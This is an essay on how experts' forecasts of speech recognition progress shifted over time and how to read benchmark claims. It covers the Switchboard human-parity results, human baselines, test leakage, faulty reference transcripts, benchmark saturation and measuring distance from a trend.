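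Captions and dictation depend more directly on accuracy, and their forecast dates receded more slowly after 2009. The expected wait for automatic captions fell from 11 years in 2009 to 8 in 2015 and 4 in 2021. In 2021 the median respondent thought that the statement about dictation on new PCs had come true in 2020, but the median date for people creating most text by continuous speech recognition was 2050. One respondent in 2015 remarked that accuracy was not the only obstacle to widespread dictation, because users often don't formulate their sentences clearly.

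Forecasts about methods moved the other way, to earlier dates. In 2003, 41% of respondents thought most recognisers would never abandon hidden Markov models, and the median date for abandoning them was 2040. By 2015 the median was 2025 and only 9% said "never", and in 2021 nobody did. The median date for abandoning n-gram models came forward by 70 years. This makes sense, since researchers choose their own methods and can watch colleagues drop old ones, but have no special knowledge of what drivers or airline passengers will want. Respondents also revised forecasts about methods more readily than forecasts about results. From 2003 to 2021 the date for abandoning hidden Markov models moved 15 years earlier, while the date for matching the average transcriber did not move.

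The 1997 forecasts turned out to be too hopeful, although attendees had kept them out of print for fear of looking too gloomy. Ten of the twelve statements had a median date rather than "never". For nine of those ten, the 2021 median is between 5 and 23 years later than the 1997 one. All nine of the 1997 dates had passed by 2021, and that year's respondents still placed seven of the nine events in the future. The median for the tenth, a ten-minute telephone conversation, moved earlier, from 2050 to 2030. Moore and Marxer think the likely reason was the growing effectiveness of large language models.

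### Kurzweil's dates

Six of the statements Moore added in 2003 draw on two books by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* and *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which contain dated predictions about computing. Kurzweil had expected all six developments by 2019.

| Statement, shortened | Kurzweil | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People create most text by speaking | 2009 | 2100 | Never | 2050 | 2050 |
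| Answering machines find out what callers want | 2000s | 2015 | 2020 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Most routine business is with a virtual person | 2009 | 2043 | 2060 | 2040 | 2070 |
| Telephones translate between two speakers | 2000s | 2030 | 2040 | 2035 | 2034 |
| Most computer use is by gesture and two-way speech | 2019 | 2053 | 2100 | 2045 | 2050 |
| Pocket listening machines for deaf people are common | 2019 | 2020 | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 |

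The speech researchers were more cautious than Kurzweil on every statement in every survey. In 2021, after all his dates had passed, the median respondent still placed all six developments in the future. For four of them, the researchers' 2003 forecasts were at least 20 years later than his, and their caution looks justified.

The respondents were not always right, though. In 2003 they expected the pocket listening machines in 2020, only a year later than Kurzweil did, and the 2021 respondents moved the date to 2026. They also expected conversational answering machines in 2015, but that date passed without them.

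Whether Kurzweil was right about translating telephones depends on how strictly one reads the statement, which requires only that the telephones "allow" two people without a common language to speak. Microsoft's Skype Translator, which appeared in 2014, did this for some languages, so on a literal reading his prediction was perhaps five years early. The median respondents of 2015 and 2021 expected such telephones in the mid-2030s, so they must have had a much higher standard of quality or availability in mind. Kurzweil's critics and defenders could both cite this row, because nobody wrote down in advance what would count.

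### Machine learning researchers from 2016 to 2022

In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 17 people estimated when there would be even odds of a top laboratory being able to transcribe accented speech in noise. Their median was ten years, or 2026, and half of them gave between 5 and 10 years. The year before, speech researchers had given 2030 for the ASRU statement. That statement is about accuracy in general rather than what a top laboratory could do, so the two questions differ, but the speech specialists were at least not the more optimistic group.

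Two of the survey's tasks concern vision. In one, a system must group images of objects it has never seen into the right classes, after training on different but similar classes. In the other, it sees a single labelled image of a new object, such as a platypus, and must then recognise the object in real scenes as well as a typical person.

Zhang and colleagues asked about all three tasks again in 2019. They published the results both by their own method, which uses the median parameters of the respondents' curves, and by averaging the curves.

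| Task | 2016, median parameters | 2019, median parameters | 2016, average of curves | 2019, average of curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing accented speech in noise | 2026.6 | 2024.9 | 2024.3 | 2025.0 |
| Grouping images of unseen objects | 2034.8 | 2025.4 | 2023.8 | 2023.0 |
| Recognising an object from one example | 2031.1 | 2030.5 | 2025.9 | 2028.0 |

For transcription, the date forecast in 2019 is almost two years earlier under the first method and slightly later under the second. With about 30 forecasts in each year, neither change is distinguishable from noise. The tests gave p-values of 0.62 and 0.75, so differences at least this large would arise more than half the time if opinion had not changed. The harder standard in the 2019 wording could also explain a small shift to a later date.

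The first method puts the forecast for image grouping more than nine years earlier in 2019 than in 2016, but most of that shift probably comes from the method. The 2016 respondents who filled in years gave a median of 4.5 years for a 50% chance, or late 2020. Those who filled in probabilities gave a median of 50% at ten years, or 2026. The combined date of 2034.8 is later than either. The shift was highly significant in one of the two tests (p = 0.0002) but not significant in the other (p = 0.20).

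A combined date can be this far out because a curve drawn from the median k and the median θ may not resemble any respondent's view. The average wait under a gamma curve is k × θ. Suppose three forecasters have k = 1, 4 and 10, and θ = 6, 8 and 0.5, so their average waits are 6, 32 and 5 years. The median k is 4 and the median θ is 6, so the combined wait is 24 years, although two of the three expect the milestone in about five or six years. When a group's date moves by many years under one method and hardly at all under another, the individual answers are a safer guide.

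Of the 49 people who answered in both 2016 and 2019, only six forecast transcription, because each person forecast only a few of the milestones. Their combined date moved from 2028.0 to 2027.4 under one method and from 2027.3 to 2027.2 under the other. Among the five who answered in years, the median time to even odds was ten years in 2016 and seven years in 2019, which is 2026 both times. So these few people, like the speech researchers, kept roughly the same date after the parity announcement.

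Groups this small can also produce absurd results. Only two people forecast image grouping in both years, and under the median-parameters method their combined forecast moved from 2037.9 to 2404.6. Pooling all the milestones helps somewhat. Across 58 pairs of forecasts from people who filled in years, the predicted waits were longer in 2019 than in 2016 (p = 0.04), the opposite of what one would expect from people impressed by recent progress. The harder wording may explain some of this.

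AI Impacts repeated its survey in the summer of 2022 with the original wording. The simplest series to follow is the median date for a 50% chance among respondents who answered with years. Asterisk gives this date for the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and readers can calculate the 2019 figure from Zhang and colleagues' data.

| Task | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing accented speech in noise | 2026 | 2024 | 2027 |
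| Grouping images of unseen objects | 2020.5 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Recognising an object from one example | 2024 | 2029 | 2027 |

Over the six years, the forecast date for transcription moved one year later, and the dates for the two vision tasks moved three to four and a half years later. The expected waits still got shorter, from 10 years to 5 for transcription and from 8 to 5 for recognition from one example. Across all 32 tasks in the survey, the median change was a delay of three years.

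In the Asterisk essay, Scott Alexander suspects that many respondents don't work out a date. Instead, they pick a wait that sounds right for a problem that is hard but not impossible, and would pick much the same wait in any year. A three-year shift over six years is about halfway between keeping the same date and always naming the same wait. But this is weak evidence of carelessness, because a sensible forecaster who thinks a milestone equally likely at any time in a fixed period would also move her median three years later after six years without it.

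Image grouping is stronger evidence for Alexander's suspicion. He counts the task as achieved in 2021, but the 2022 respondents still thought it was three years away. Either they had not followed the work, or they had a stricter standard than he did. Alexander is not entirely consistent himself, listing transcription as achieved in 2022 in one table and as unachieved in the next.

### The shift in 2023

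Grace and colleagues report that between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the combined forecast dates for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier and those for 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. They tested each change by comparing averages after discarding the most extreme answers at both ends.

| Task | Years earlier in 2023 | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing accented speech in noise | 2.74 | 1.06 to 4.41 | 0.012 |
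| Grouping images of unseen objects | 0.23 | −1.79 to 2.25 | 0.81 |
| Recognising an object from one example | 1.20 | −2.25 to 4.65 | 0.48 |

The 2.74-year difference for transcription probably describes only half the sample. Grace and colleagues explain the test using the question on automating all occupations, where they apply it to the respondents who filled in years, and the task results come from the same table. Forecasts from the respondents who filled in probabilities may have changed by a different amount. It is also unclear whether the table compares predicted dates or the predicted number of years until those dates. If it compares numbers of years, about one year of each difference is just the time between the two surveys, and the predicted dates for the two vision tasks barely changed or even moved later.

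The researchers tested 32 tasks, so one would expect one or two p-values below 0.05 by chance, and they found seven. This suggests a general move towards earlier dates, but is weaker evidence about any particular task. A strict correction for 32 tests would require a p-value below about 0.0016, and the one for transcription is higher.

These figures also do not establish that opinion moved more on speech than on vision. The result is statistically significant for transcription and not for the vision tasks, but the interval for recognition from one example is wide enough to easily include a shift of 2.74 years. The evidence of a difference is stronger for image grouping, though its interval also overlaps the one for transcription.

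If the shift on transcription is real, a likely cause is OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, released in September 2022, between the two surveys. Respondents could try it on their own recordings, which they could not do with the system behind the Switchboard result. But ChatGPT also came out in that period and may have made people more optimistic about AI in general. Forecasts for translating speech in a new language came forward by a similar amount (2.7 years), and those for writing a best-selling novel by twice as much.

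These views are no longer current. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the survey's 1,580 respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey. Forecast dates for speech and vision may have moved earlier as well, but a change in the date for all tasks is a poor guide to the date for one. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation in 2019 between the two kinds of forecast.

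Even the newest answers were nearly two years old when published. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, since these companies publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts recruits. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts of AI in general with the 18 months of progress that followed and concluded that experts had underestimated it. A 2027 date for transcription therefore records what respondents thought in 2022.

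The speech researchers' answers are older still. Moore and Marxer expect the next ASRU survey in 2027. By then, about 40% of the thirty statements should have come true if the 2021 medians are right. Several of the median dates have already passed, including 2025 for automatic captions and for the end of hidden Markov models in most recognisers. The statements don't specify who decides whether they have come true, so the 2027 respondents will in effect grade the 2021 forecasts when they record whether and when each event happened.

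### A one-year forecast that speech recognition would be solved

In January 2017, soon after the Switchboard announcement, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gave a 60% chance that speech recognition would be "essentially solved" by the end of the year. He would have to score the forecast himself within twelve months. He defined "essentially solved" as better-than-human results on most recognised benchmarks, "say, 7 out of 10 of those suggested by asking relevant experts". Systems would have to be better than the average human and also competitive with teams of people.

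Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, scored this forecast as false. He had not asked any experts for a list of ten benchmarks, and relied instead on the lack of any such claim from the top laboratories and on a recent essay about how noise, accents and overlapping voices still caused recognition errors. This test was broader than the one he had written down. The verdict would probably have been the same under the original rule, because he knew of superhuman claims on only some additional benchmarks, but without the list nobody can check whether the threshold of seven was met.

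Over the twelve forecasts he could score, Brundage's Brier score was 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50% every time. Without the speech forecast it would have been 0.21, so that miss made little difference. All of his errors, including this one, came from expecting too much progress in the short term. He attributed this partly to how he had set the questions, since several had no upper limit and he could not have been wrong on those by expecting too little.

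Brundage blamed the speech forecast on not knowing the field well and on putting too much weight on the optimism one relevant expert had expressed about a year and a half earlier. His forecasts of scores on Atari video games, which he had made by extending a chart of past results, mostly came true. He resolved to forecast mainly in areas he had studied and to seek out sceptics.

He revised his view of speech recognition less than his view of his own forecasting. He thought the goal might have been achievable in 2017 with more training data, since he had seen little use of collections larger than about 20,000 hours of transcribed speech. He thought it might take a few hundred thousand hours to find out. If he had listed ten benchmarks in January 2017, he could have drawn the same kind of chart for speech that had worked well for him on Atari.

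## Reading a new benchmark result

Three months before Brundage wrote his forecast, Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft announced human parity on Switchboard. They reported a word error rate (WER) of 5.8% for their system and 5.9% for professional transcribers. On the harder CallHome calls, the system got 11.0% and the transcribers 11.3%.

Some readers revised their views immediately. In a reaction included in Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016), the linguist Geoffrey Pullum wrote that he had been wrong to think in the 1980s that machines would need forty or fifty years to recognise connected speech. Another reader asked who had produced the perfect transcript that showed the professionals to be wrong 5.9% of the time. It is safer to ask such questions before revising, because a correct measurement can support a much weaker claim than its headline.

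### Which people the system matched

Before 2016, researchers usually quoted a human error rate of 4% for transcribing telephone conversations. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, traced this number to a "personal communication" with no data behind it. They were on the Microsoft team that had decided to measure the human baseline itself.

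Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of recordings at a time to a commercial transcription company. One week the researchers added the Switchboard and CallHome test calls to the batch without comment. One person transcribed each snippet, and a second listened and corrected the transcript. The 5.9% is therefore the error rate of professionals doing routine work. That makes it a sensible baseline for deciding whether to replace a bulk transcription service, but weak evidence of how well people can transcribe when they try hard.

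A team at IBM worked with the transcription company Appen to try to measure how accurately people transcribe telephone conversations. According to *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Appen chose four native speakers of US English with good records and taught them the conventions of the official transcripts. Three of them independently transcribed all the calls, spending 12 to 14 hours on each hour of speech. The fourth, a senior transcriber, then checked all three versions.

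| Transcriber or system | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's usual company, after its own check | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Appen transcriber 1, before and after checking | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
| Appen transcriber 2, before and after checking | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| Appen transcriber 3, before and after checking | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |
| Microsoft's system, October 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
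| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM used the best checked transcript as its human baseline, with error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, and concluded that machines had not reached parity. This baseline is demanding because the researchers picked the best transcriber after seeing the scores. The three checked transcripts average 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome, and Microsoft's system does worse than that average too. On CallHome, it makes more errors than any of the three transcribers made before their transcripts were checked.

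The two human baselines are much further apart on CallHome than on Switchboard, probably because the transcribers had different amounts of context. Stolcke and Droppo report that Appen's transcribers could listen to the whole conversation, while Microsoft's got isolated snippets from one side of the call. Friends and relatives leave a lot unsaid, so a snippet can be very hard to follow. Microsoft's transcribers also skipped many more small words, leaving out "I" 73 times on CallHome, compared with 20 times for IBM's best transcriber.

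The Linguistic Data Consortium, which wrote the official transcripts, also found that transcribers disagree less when they take more care. On a 2003 set of telephone calls, very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of the words, compared with 9.6% when they worked quickly. More listening would presumably lower the human error rate further, but not to zero. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites a finding that 95% of the remaining disagreements between very careful transcribers are judgment calls, over things like contractions, rapid speech and false starts. Transcribers could agree on a rule for such cases and still not know what the speaker said.

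Part of the measured human error also comes from transcribers not knowing the official conventions. Microsoft's transcribers, unlike Appen's, had not learned them in advance, so the researchers edited the human transcripts afterwards to remove systematic differences. Stolcke and Droppo admit that they did this partly by trial and error, which amounted to "cheating" in the humans' favour.

In August 2017, Xiong, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft accepted IBM's harder human baseline as the target and reported matching it, with a WER of 5.1% on Switchboard (*The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, 2017). They also concluded that human performance falls within a range that depends on effort. The new system used the whole preceding conversation to predict the next words, context that Appen's transcribers had also had. But it was evaluated only on Switchboard, and the much larger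 gap on CallHome remained.

The claim also became more modest in the journal version, although none of the four error rates changed. The 2016 report, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, set out to measure "the human error rate". The journal version, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, by Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, measures "a human error rate" for "commercial bulk transcription" and concludes that speech recognition systems are "approximating" parity.

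As on ImageNet, the date of human parity in speech recognition depends on the human baseline. Systems matched ordinary professional transcribers in October 2016 and IBM's best transcriber on Switchboard in August 2017. On CallHome, neither IBM's system nor Microsoft's first one came within three percentage points of the same transcriber's error rate.

### How many words the margin was

The Switchboard test contains about 21,400 words, so the system's lead of 0.1 percentage points over Microsoft's transcribers means it made roughly 21 fewer errors. On CallHome it made about 65 fewer. Stolcke and Droppo ran the standard significance tests and found no reliable difference between the human and machine error rates. The October result was effectively a tie, and a second batch of calls could easily have put either side ahead.

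The errors were also alike. Speakers who were hard for the machine to transcribe tended to be hard for people too, with a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. At a conference in 2017, the researchers showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts, one by a person and one by the machine, and asked which was which. The visitors chose correctly in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not clearly better than guessing. They saw only the text, one short passage at a time, so the experiment could have missed differences that matter in a longer conversation.

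The researchers found one clear difference between the machine and the human transcribers. On the Switchboard calls, the machine wrote "uh-huh" or something similar for a hesitation such as "uh" 29 times, and the humans did so 4 times. The mistake counts as one word error in the WER, but it turns a sign that the speaker wants to keep talking into an invitation for the other person to go on.

### What the test leaves out

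In October 2017 the speech researcher Awni Hannun published *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*. He called the recent improvements astounding, but compared claiming human-level performance to judging a self-driving car by a test in one town, on a sunny day, without traffic. He focused mostly on speech that the Switchboard benchmark doesn't contain.

Switchboard has an obvious gap in accents, because its speakers are native and mostly American. Accents also complicate the human baseline. In a comparison by the Chinese company Baidu, human transcribers did worse on non-American accents, which Hannun attributed to the transcribers being mostly American. A system could reach "parity" on Scottish English just because the human transcribers found it hard too.

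Switchboard also has little background noise. Hannun notes that the noise in a moving car can be 5 decibels louder than the speech, or about three times as powerful. People still understand each other fairly well in those conditions, but the accuracy of 2017 speech recognisers fell faster than people's as noise increased.

The calls also put each speaker on a separate channel, so the system rarely had to work out who was talking. A few CallHome recordings have a second person on one side of the line. Microsoft's system assumed one speaker per channel, and its error rates for two of these secondary speakers were 37.5% and 64.7%.

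Hannun pointed out that with a WER of 5% and sentences of 20 words, there is on average one error per sentence, and in the worst case every sentence contains one. The transcript is fine if those errors are harmless, but it may be useless if they fall on names and numbers. His impression was that human transcribers made fewer drastic errors. The conference experiment gives some evidence against this, although the visitors were judging which transcript looked human, not how badly it distorted the meaning.

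His last objection was about delay and computing requirements. The record-setting systems processed each utterance both forwards and backwards, so they could not start until the speaker had finished. They also combined many recognisers. Microsoft's individual recognisers had error rates between 6.4% and 7.7% on Switchboard, and only the combination, at 5.8%, beat the 5.9% human baseline. Hannun thought such combinations were rarely worth the extra computing in a product. Beaver, however, thought the 2016 system was fast enough for some commercial uses.

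Microsoft did not dispute most of this. Its announcement of the 5.1% result listed noisy rooms with distant microphones, accented speech and languages with little training data as unsolved, along with understanding what the words mean. Its disagreement with Hannun was mostly about how broadly to use the phrase "human parity". Later measurements supported Hannun's caution. In 2022 Beaver cited tests in which commercial services got 10% to 14% of words wrong on YouTube clips, 32% to 59% for non-native speakers, and 78% to 89% for people with speech disorders.

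Forecasters could count the 2017 Switchboard result in full if they had predicted transcription of Switchboard calls, but should have counted it only as progress on one fairly easy kind of speech if they had predicted transcription of "speech" in general. They can check how far a result applies by listing the speakers, rooms and microphones their forecast covers, then seeing which of them the test contains.

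### Test material in the training data

Researchers call it leakage or contamination when test material gets into the training data. The overlap varies in degree. The system may have trained on the exact test recordings, on the same sentences in written form, or only on other recordings of the same people.

Switchboard has the mildest kind of leak between training and test data. IBM's team pointed out that 36 of the 40 test speakers also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. They argued that this made the error rate deceptively low, because recognisers are good at memorising speech patterns.

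Stolcke and Droppo checked their own speech recognition system for leakage. Its average error rate was 5.9% for the 36 speakers who were also in its training data and 7.5% for the other four. Human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed the same pattern, with 6.0% and 7.7%, so the four unfamiliar speakers were harder to understand. Four people are too few to rule out a small benefit from leakage, but when a system does better on material it may have seen, it is useful to check whether people do too.

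IBM's second argument, which the speaker comparison does not address, was that laboratories had been tuning their systems against the Switchboard test for years. One reader on Language Log noted that when many designs are tried on a fixed test, one may do well by accident. IBM therefore also scored its system on four test sets that researchers had not used in more than a decade, and its error rates were 7.1% to 8.3%, against 5.5% on Switchboard. On the 2003 set, its error rate was 8.0%, between the Linguistic Data Consortium's figures for quick transcribers (9.6%) and careful ones (4.1% to 4.5%). The comparison is rough, because the consortium measured disagreement between transcribers rather than errors against an answer key, but it suggests that parity with careful transcribers was further away than the Switchboard scores implied.

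Test data can also leak through the large language models that many modern recognisers combine with a component that processes sound. These models are trained on huge collections of text to predict the next word, and those collections include many of the books that LibriSpeech's volunteers read aloud. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) found that 6,873 of the 11,126 LibriSpeech test and development sentences come from books in the Pile, a widely used collection. They also found that nearly a third of the English test and development sentences in Common Voice, a set of volunteers' recordings, appear word for word in the Pile's Wikipedia articles.

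To measure the effect of test sentences leaking into training data, researchers trained pairs of language models that were identical except that one of each pair was also trained on the books some of the sentences came from. They then built a speech recogniser on each model. On LibriSpeech's clean test set, the recogniser with the contaminated model had a word error rate of 3.50% on the leaked sentences, against 3.94% for the uncontaminated one. Its error rate was also lower on sentences that had not leaked, at 3.61% against 3.96%. The leak therefore lowered the error rate by about 0.1 percentage points at most. On the noisier test set, results on the leaked sentences were slightly worse.

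The leak was large but had little effect on the score, at least in this experiment. The contaminated models still assigned higher probabilities to the leaked sentences, and this effect grew with model size and the number of times the books appeared in training, so a much larger commercial model could benefit more. A leak gives a forecaster reason to look for a score on unseen material, but does not by itself justify discarding the result.

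### Errors in the answer key

Errors in reference transcripts can add several percentage points to measured WER. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, corrected the transcripts of two public speech benchmarks by hand. *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) reports that the average WER then fell by 3.5 percentage points on VoxPopuli, a set of parliamentary speeches, and by 5.6 points on Earnings22, a set of company earnings calls, although no system had improved. In one typical error, the reference began "Mr President" where the speaker had said "Thank you Mr President". The company dropped a third test, of meetings recorded from a distant microphone, because fixing its transcripts would have required too many judgment calls.

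Wrong reference transcripts raise the word error rate (WER) of every faithful system by about the same amount, but they distort comparisons once some systems learn to reproduce the mistakes. Lebryk and colleagues compared 11 open models on VoxPopuli. The six with the lowest WERs, 5.4% to 5.8%, repeated the wrong wording in 18% to 30% of the places where the reference was wrong. The models with a WER of 6.5% or more did so in at most 10% of those places.

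Because roughly 3% of the reference words are wrong, a model that copies 18% to 30% of those mistakes lowers its WER by about 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points, and one that copies 10% lowers it by about 0.3 points. The gap between the two groups is at least 0.7 points, so copying could explain a good part of it.

*Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, describes a European Parliament recording from the VoxPopuli benchmark in which "Thank you" is clearly audible but missing from the reference transcript. Six of the 11 models left the words out too. All 11 included them when a synthetic voice unconnected with the parliament read the same sentence. The six could evidently transcribe the words, but something in the sound of the original recording led them to follow the benchmark's transcription patterns instead. Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation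 to the end of VoxPopuli clips largely stopped this copying in five models.

The researchers also silenced numbers in the recordings. On LibriSpeech, some of the best models still wrote down the missing number 30% to 40% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some numbers can be guessed from the rest of the sentence, and the recovery rates on freshly collected recordings were only slightly lower. The method is still worth copying, because if a system gives the expected answer after the evidence has been removed, its score measures something other than perception. Goyal and colleagues criticised older video collections on similar grounds, since a system could name the action from a single frame.

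Overlap between training and test speakers does not seem to be the cause. In the commonly used version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, but the models copied mistakes no more often for those speakers than for others. Lebryk and colleagues don't know how the copying arises during training. They note that most of the models that copy often had trained on less than a million hours of speech, while Qwen3, which rarely copies, had trained on 40 million.

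Comparing two rankings suggests how misleading public scores can be. In the March 2026 ranking by Srivastav and colleagues, which uses public recordings, Cohere's Transcribe came first with a word error rate of 5.42%, and OpenAI's older Whisper Large v3 had 7.44%. That two-point lead disappears on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives half its weight to private recordings and half to corrected transcripts. There, Cohere's model has 4.6%, and Whisper has 4.1% or 4.5%, depending on which of two hosts runs it. The recordings and scoring rules differ, so copied mistakes are only one possible reason. A third host's version of Whisper scores 10.1% on the same index, so a model's name does not identify exactly which version was tested.

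### Scores too close together to read

Saturation is easiest to see in hindsight, as on ImageNet. While it is happening, the usual sign is that the leading systems have similar scores. In the March 2026 ranking of short English clips, the second-placed system was 0.05 percentage points behind the first, and the whole top ten lay within 0.63 points. Correcting the reference transcripts of a single dataset moves scores by several times that much, so the order of the top ten is very weak evidence of which system recognizes speech best.

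Switchboard, a speech recognition test, probably became saturated in 2017. The best error rate, 5.1%, was already near the 4.1% to 4.5% at which very careful transcribers disagree with each other on similar calls. A forecaster who saw the error rate level off after that might conclude that progress in speech recognition had slowed, or that the problem was solved. A saturated test supports neither conclusion, so she would need a harder test to tell.

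People who maintain speech benchmarks have been building harder ones. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes scripted speech with American accents as "often saturated". The company added about 30 hours of private recordings to its leaderboard, covering scripted and conversational speech, and American, Australian, Canadian, Indian and British accents. It publishes only averages over several sets so that developers cannot tune a system to one of them.

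The private recordings come from two companies that also sell speech data for training, so a system trained on similar material from the same seller may have an advantage. Hugging Face therefore leaves the private sets out of the ranking by default, though readers can switch them on.

### Speech recognition in late 2026

Many of the weaknesses Hannun listed have shrunk since 2017, though not equally. The best general figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. The lowest WER on its index fell from 2.3% in February 2026 to 1.7% in late November, for a preview model from Alibaba, and several other systems were at about 2%. The company has revised the index slightly, but the system that led in February now scores 2.2%, so most of the improvement is real.

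| Kind of speech | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed English: prompts for voice assistants, parliament, earnings calls (corrected transcripts) | 1.7% | November 2026 |
| Prompts for voice assistants alone, 17 accent groups, some background noise | 1.6% | February 2026 |
| Earnings calls alone (corrected transcripts) | 4.1% | February 2026 |
| Short English clips (uncorrected transcripts) | 5.42% | March 2026 |
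| Long English recordings (uncorrected transcripts) | 7.32% | March 2026 |
| German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, average | 2.67% | March 2026 |

The second row is the most relevant to Hannun's critique. Artificial Analysis recruited people with many different accents to record themselves on their own laptops and phones, and about 30% of the recordings have background noise. The company keeps the recordings private, so developers cannot easily tune to them. The 1.6% error rate means that varied accents and everyday noise are no longer a serious obstacle for the best systems when people read a prepared text aloud. This rate is far below the human error rates on Switchboard, but nobody has published a human baseline for this test, so it does not establish parity with humans.

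Speech recognition accuracy is less certain for accents outside the usual test sets. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) introduced tests of African-accented English because such speech had been a "persistent blind spot" in mainstream benchmarks. *Evaluating Automatic Speech Recognition Models* (2026), which used recordings of Indian and other accents, still found that accuracy depended on the speaker's language and accent. An average error of 1.6% across seventeen accent groups in one test also gives little information about any single group, because it can hide a much worse result for a few speakers.

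Distance from the microphone still greatly affects the accuracy of speech recognition. Embedded Computing Design's *Beyond the Lab* reports a comparison by George Saon of IBM on recordings of meetings. For the same speech, the error rate was about 2.5 to 4 times higher from distant microphones than from close ones. Faulty reference transcripts probably do not explain the gap, since they would add about the same number of errors to both scores, which would shrink the ratio. Treble Technologies' public *ASR leaderboard* now tests systems on speech recorded across a room, with echo, noise and moving speakers, and keeps its test set hidden.

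A transcript of a conversation with several people can have every word right and still give half of them to the wrong person, so Artificial Analysis scores the assignment of words to speakers separately from WER. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) also took up Hannun's point about delay, describing a test of systems that transcribe while a person is still talking. The test reports the error rate together with the waiting time after the speaker stops. Waiting longer generally gives a better transcript, so the error rate of a system that processes finished recordings understates the errors to expect in a live conversation.

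Languages with little training data are the hardest to judge. The multilingual ranking covers only five European languages, all with plenty of recordings. Meta's Omnilingual model accepts 1,676 languages, but that count doesn't show how accurately it transcribes them, and its average word error rate on short English clips is 8.14%. A forecaster should not assume that the 2.67% error rate for the five ranked languages applies to the other 1,671.

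### A checklist

| What to check | Sign of a fault | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | Another team, using more careful people, measures a clearly lower human error rate | 5.9% and then 5.1% on Switchboard, 11.3% and then 6.8% on CallHome |
| Size of the margin | The lead amounts to a few dozen words or a handful of pictures | About 21 words on Switchboard |
| Coverage | The error rate multiplies when the speaker, room or microphone changes | Meetings heard from a distant microphone |
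| Leakage | The system does better on familiar items than on new ones, and people do not | Not found for Switchboard's speakers, small for LibriSpeech's books |
| Answer key | Several independent systems disagree with the reference in the same way | The missing "Thank you" in VoxPopuli |
| Tuning to the test | The system gives the expected answer without the evidence, or loses its lead on private data | Silenced numbers in LibriSpeech |
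| Saturation | The leaders differ by less than a correction of the answer key would change their scores | The top ten on short English clips in March 2026 |

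## Measuring how surprising a result is

A score that passes all these checks may be close to what a forecaster expected or far from it. Microsoft's error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard in October 2016 was early, late or nearly on time, depending on which older scores she had extrapolated. To measure the gap between the result and her expectation, she needs a written expectation and a unit. The unit can be years of earlier progress, a position in a forecast distribution, or a penalty such as the Brier score.

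### Distance from a trend

Accounts of Switchboard's history usually give word error rates of about 43% in 1995, 15.2% in 2004 and just under 6% in 2016. The 43% figure is for a "high-performance" IBM recogniser, according to VentureBeat's *Samsung and IBM show how Watson has improved conversational speech recognition*. In September 2016 Microsoft also said that the best published system of twenty years earlier had an error rate above 43%. People usually quote 15.2% for the system IBM built for a US government evaluation in 2004.

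A straight line through the 1995 and 2004 points loses 3.1 percentage points a year and reaches zero by 2009, which is impossible. Error rates tend to fall by a similar proportion each year, not by a similar number of points. For that reason researchers plot them on a logarithmic scale, where a fall from 40% to 20% covers the same distance as a fall from 10% to 5%. The error axis of the Switchboard chart in Saon's *Man vs. Machine in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2017) runs from 80 through 40, 20 and 10 to 5. A constant yearly percentage decline is a straight line on such a chart. If the error falls from E₁ to E₂ in n years, the rate of decline is

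r = ln(E₁ / E₂) / n

The error rate fell from 43% to 15.2% in nine years, so r is about 0.116, or roughly 11% fewer errors each year. At that rate, the error rate twelve years later, in 2016, would have been 15.2% × e^(−0.116 × 12), or about 3.8%. The actual rate was higher, at 5.8%.

The same formula converts any improvement into an equivalent number of years of earlier progress, n = ln(E₁ / E₂) / r. Going from 15.2% to 5.8% equals 8.3 years of progress at the 1995 to 2004 pace. The field took twelve years, so the 2016 result came nearly four years later than expected on this baseline.

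Few forecasters in the early 2010s would have used that baseline, because progress had almost stopped. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) gives error rates of 14% "just a few years ago", hardly better than the 2004 figure. To a forecaster who saw 14% in 2012 and expected the standstill to last, the fall to 5.8% by 2016 would have looked like 7.6 years of progress at the old pace in only four years. Even if she had expected the old pace to resume at once, she would have forecast 8.8% for 2016.

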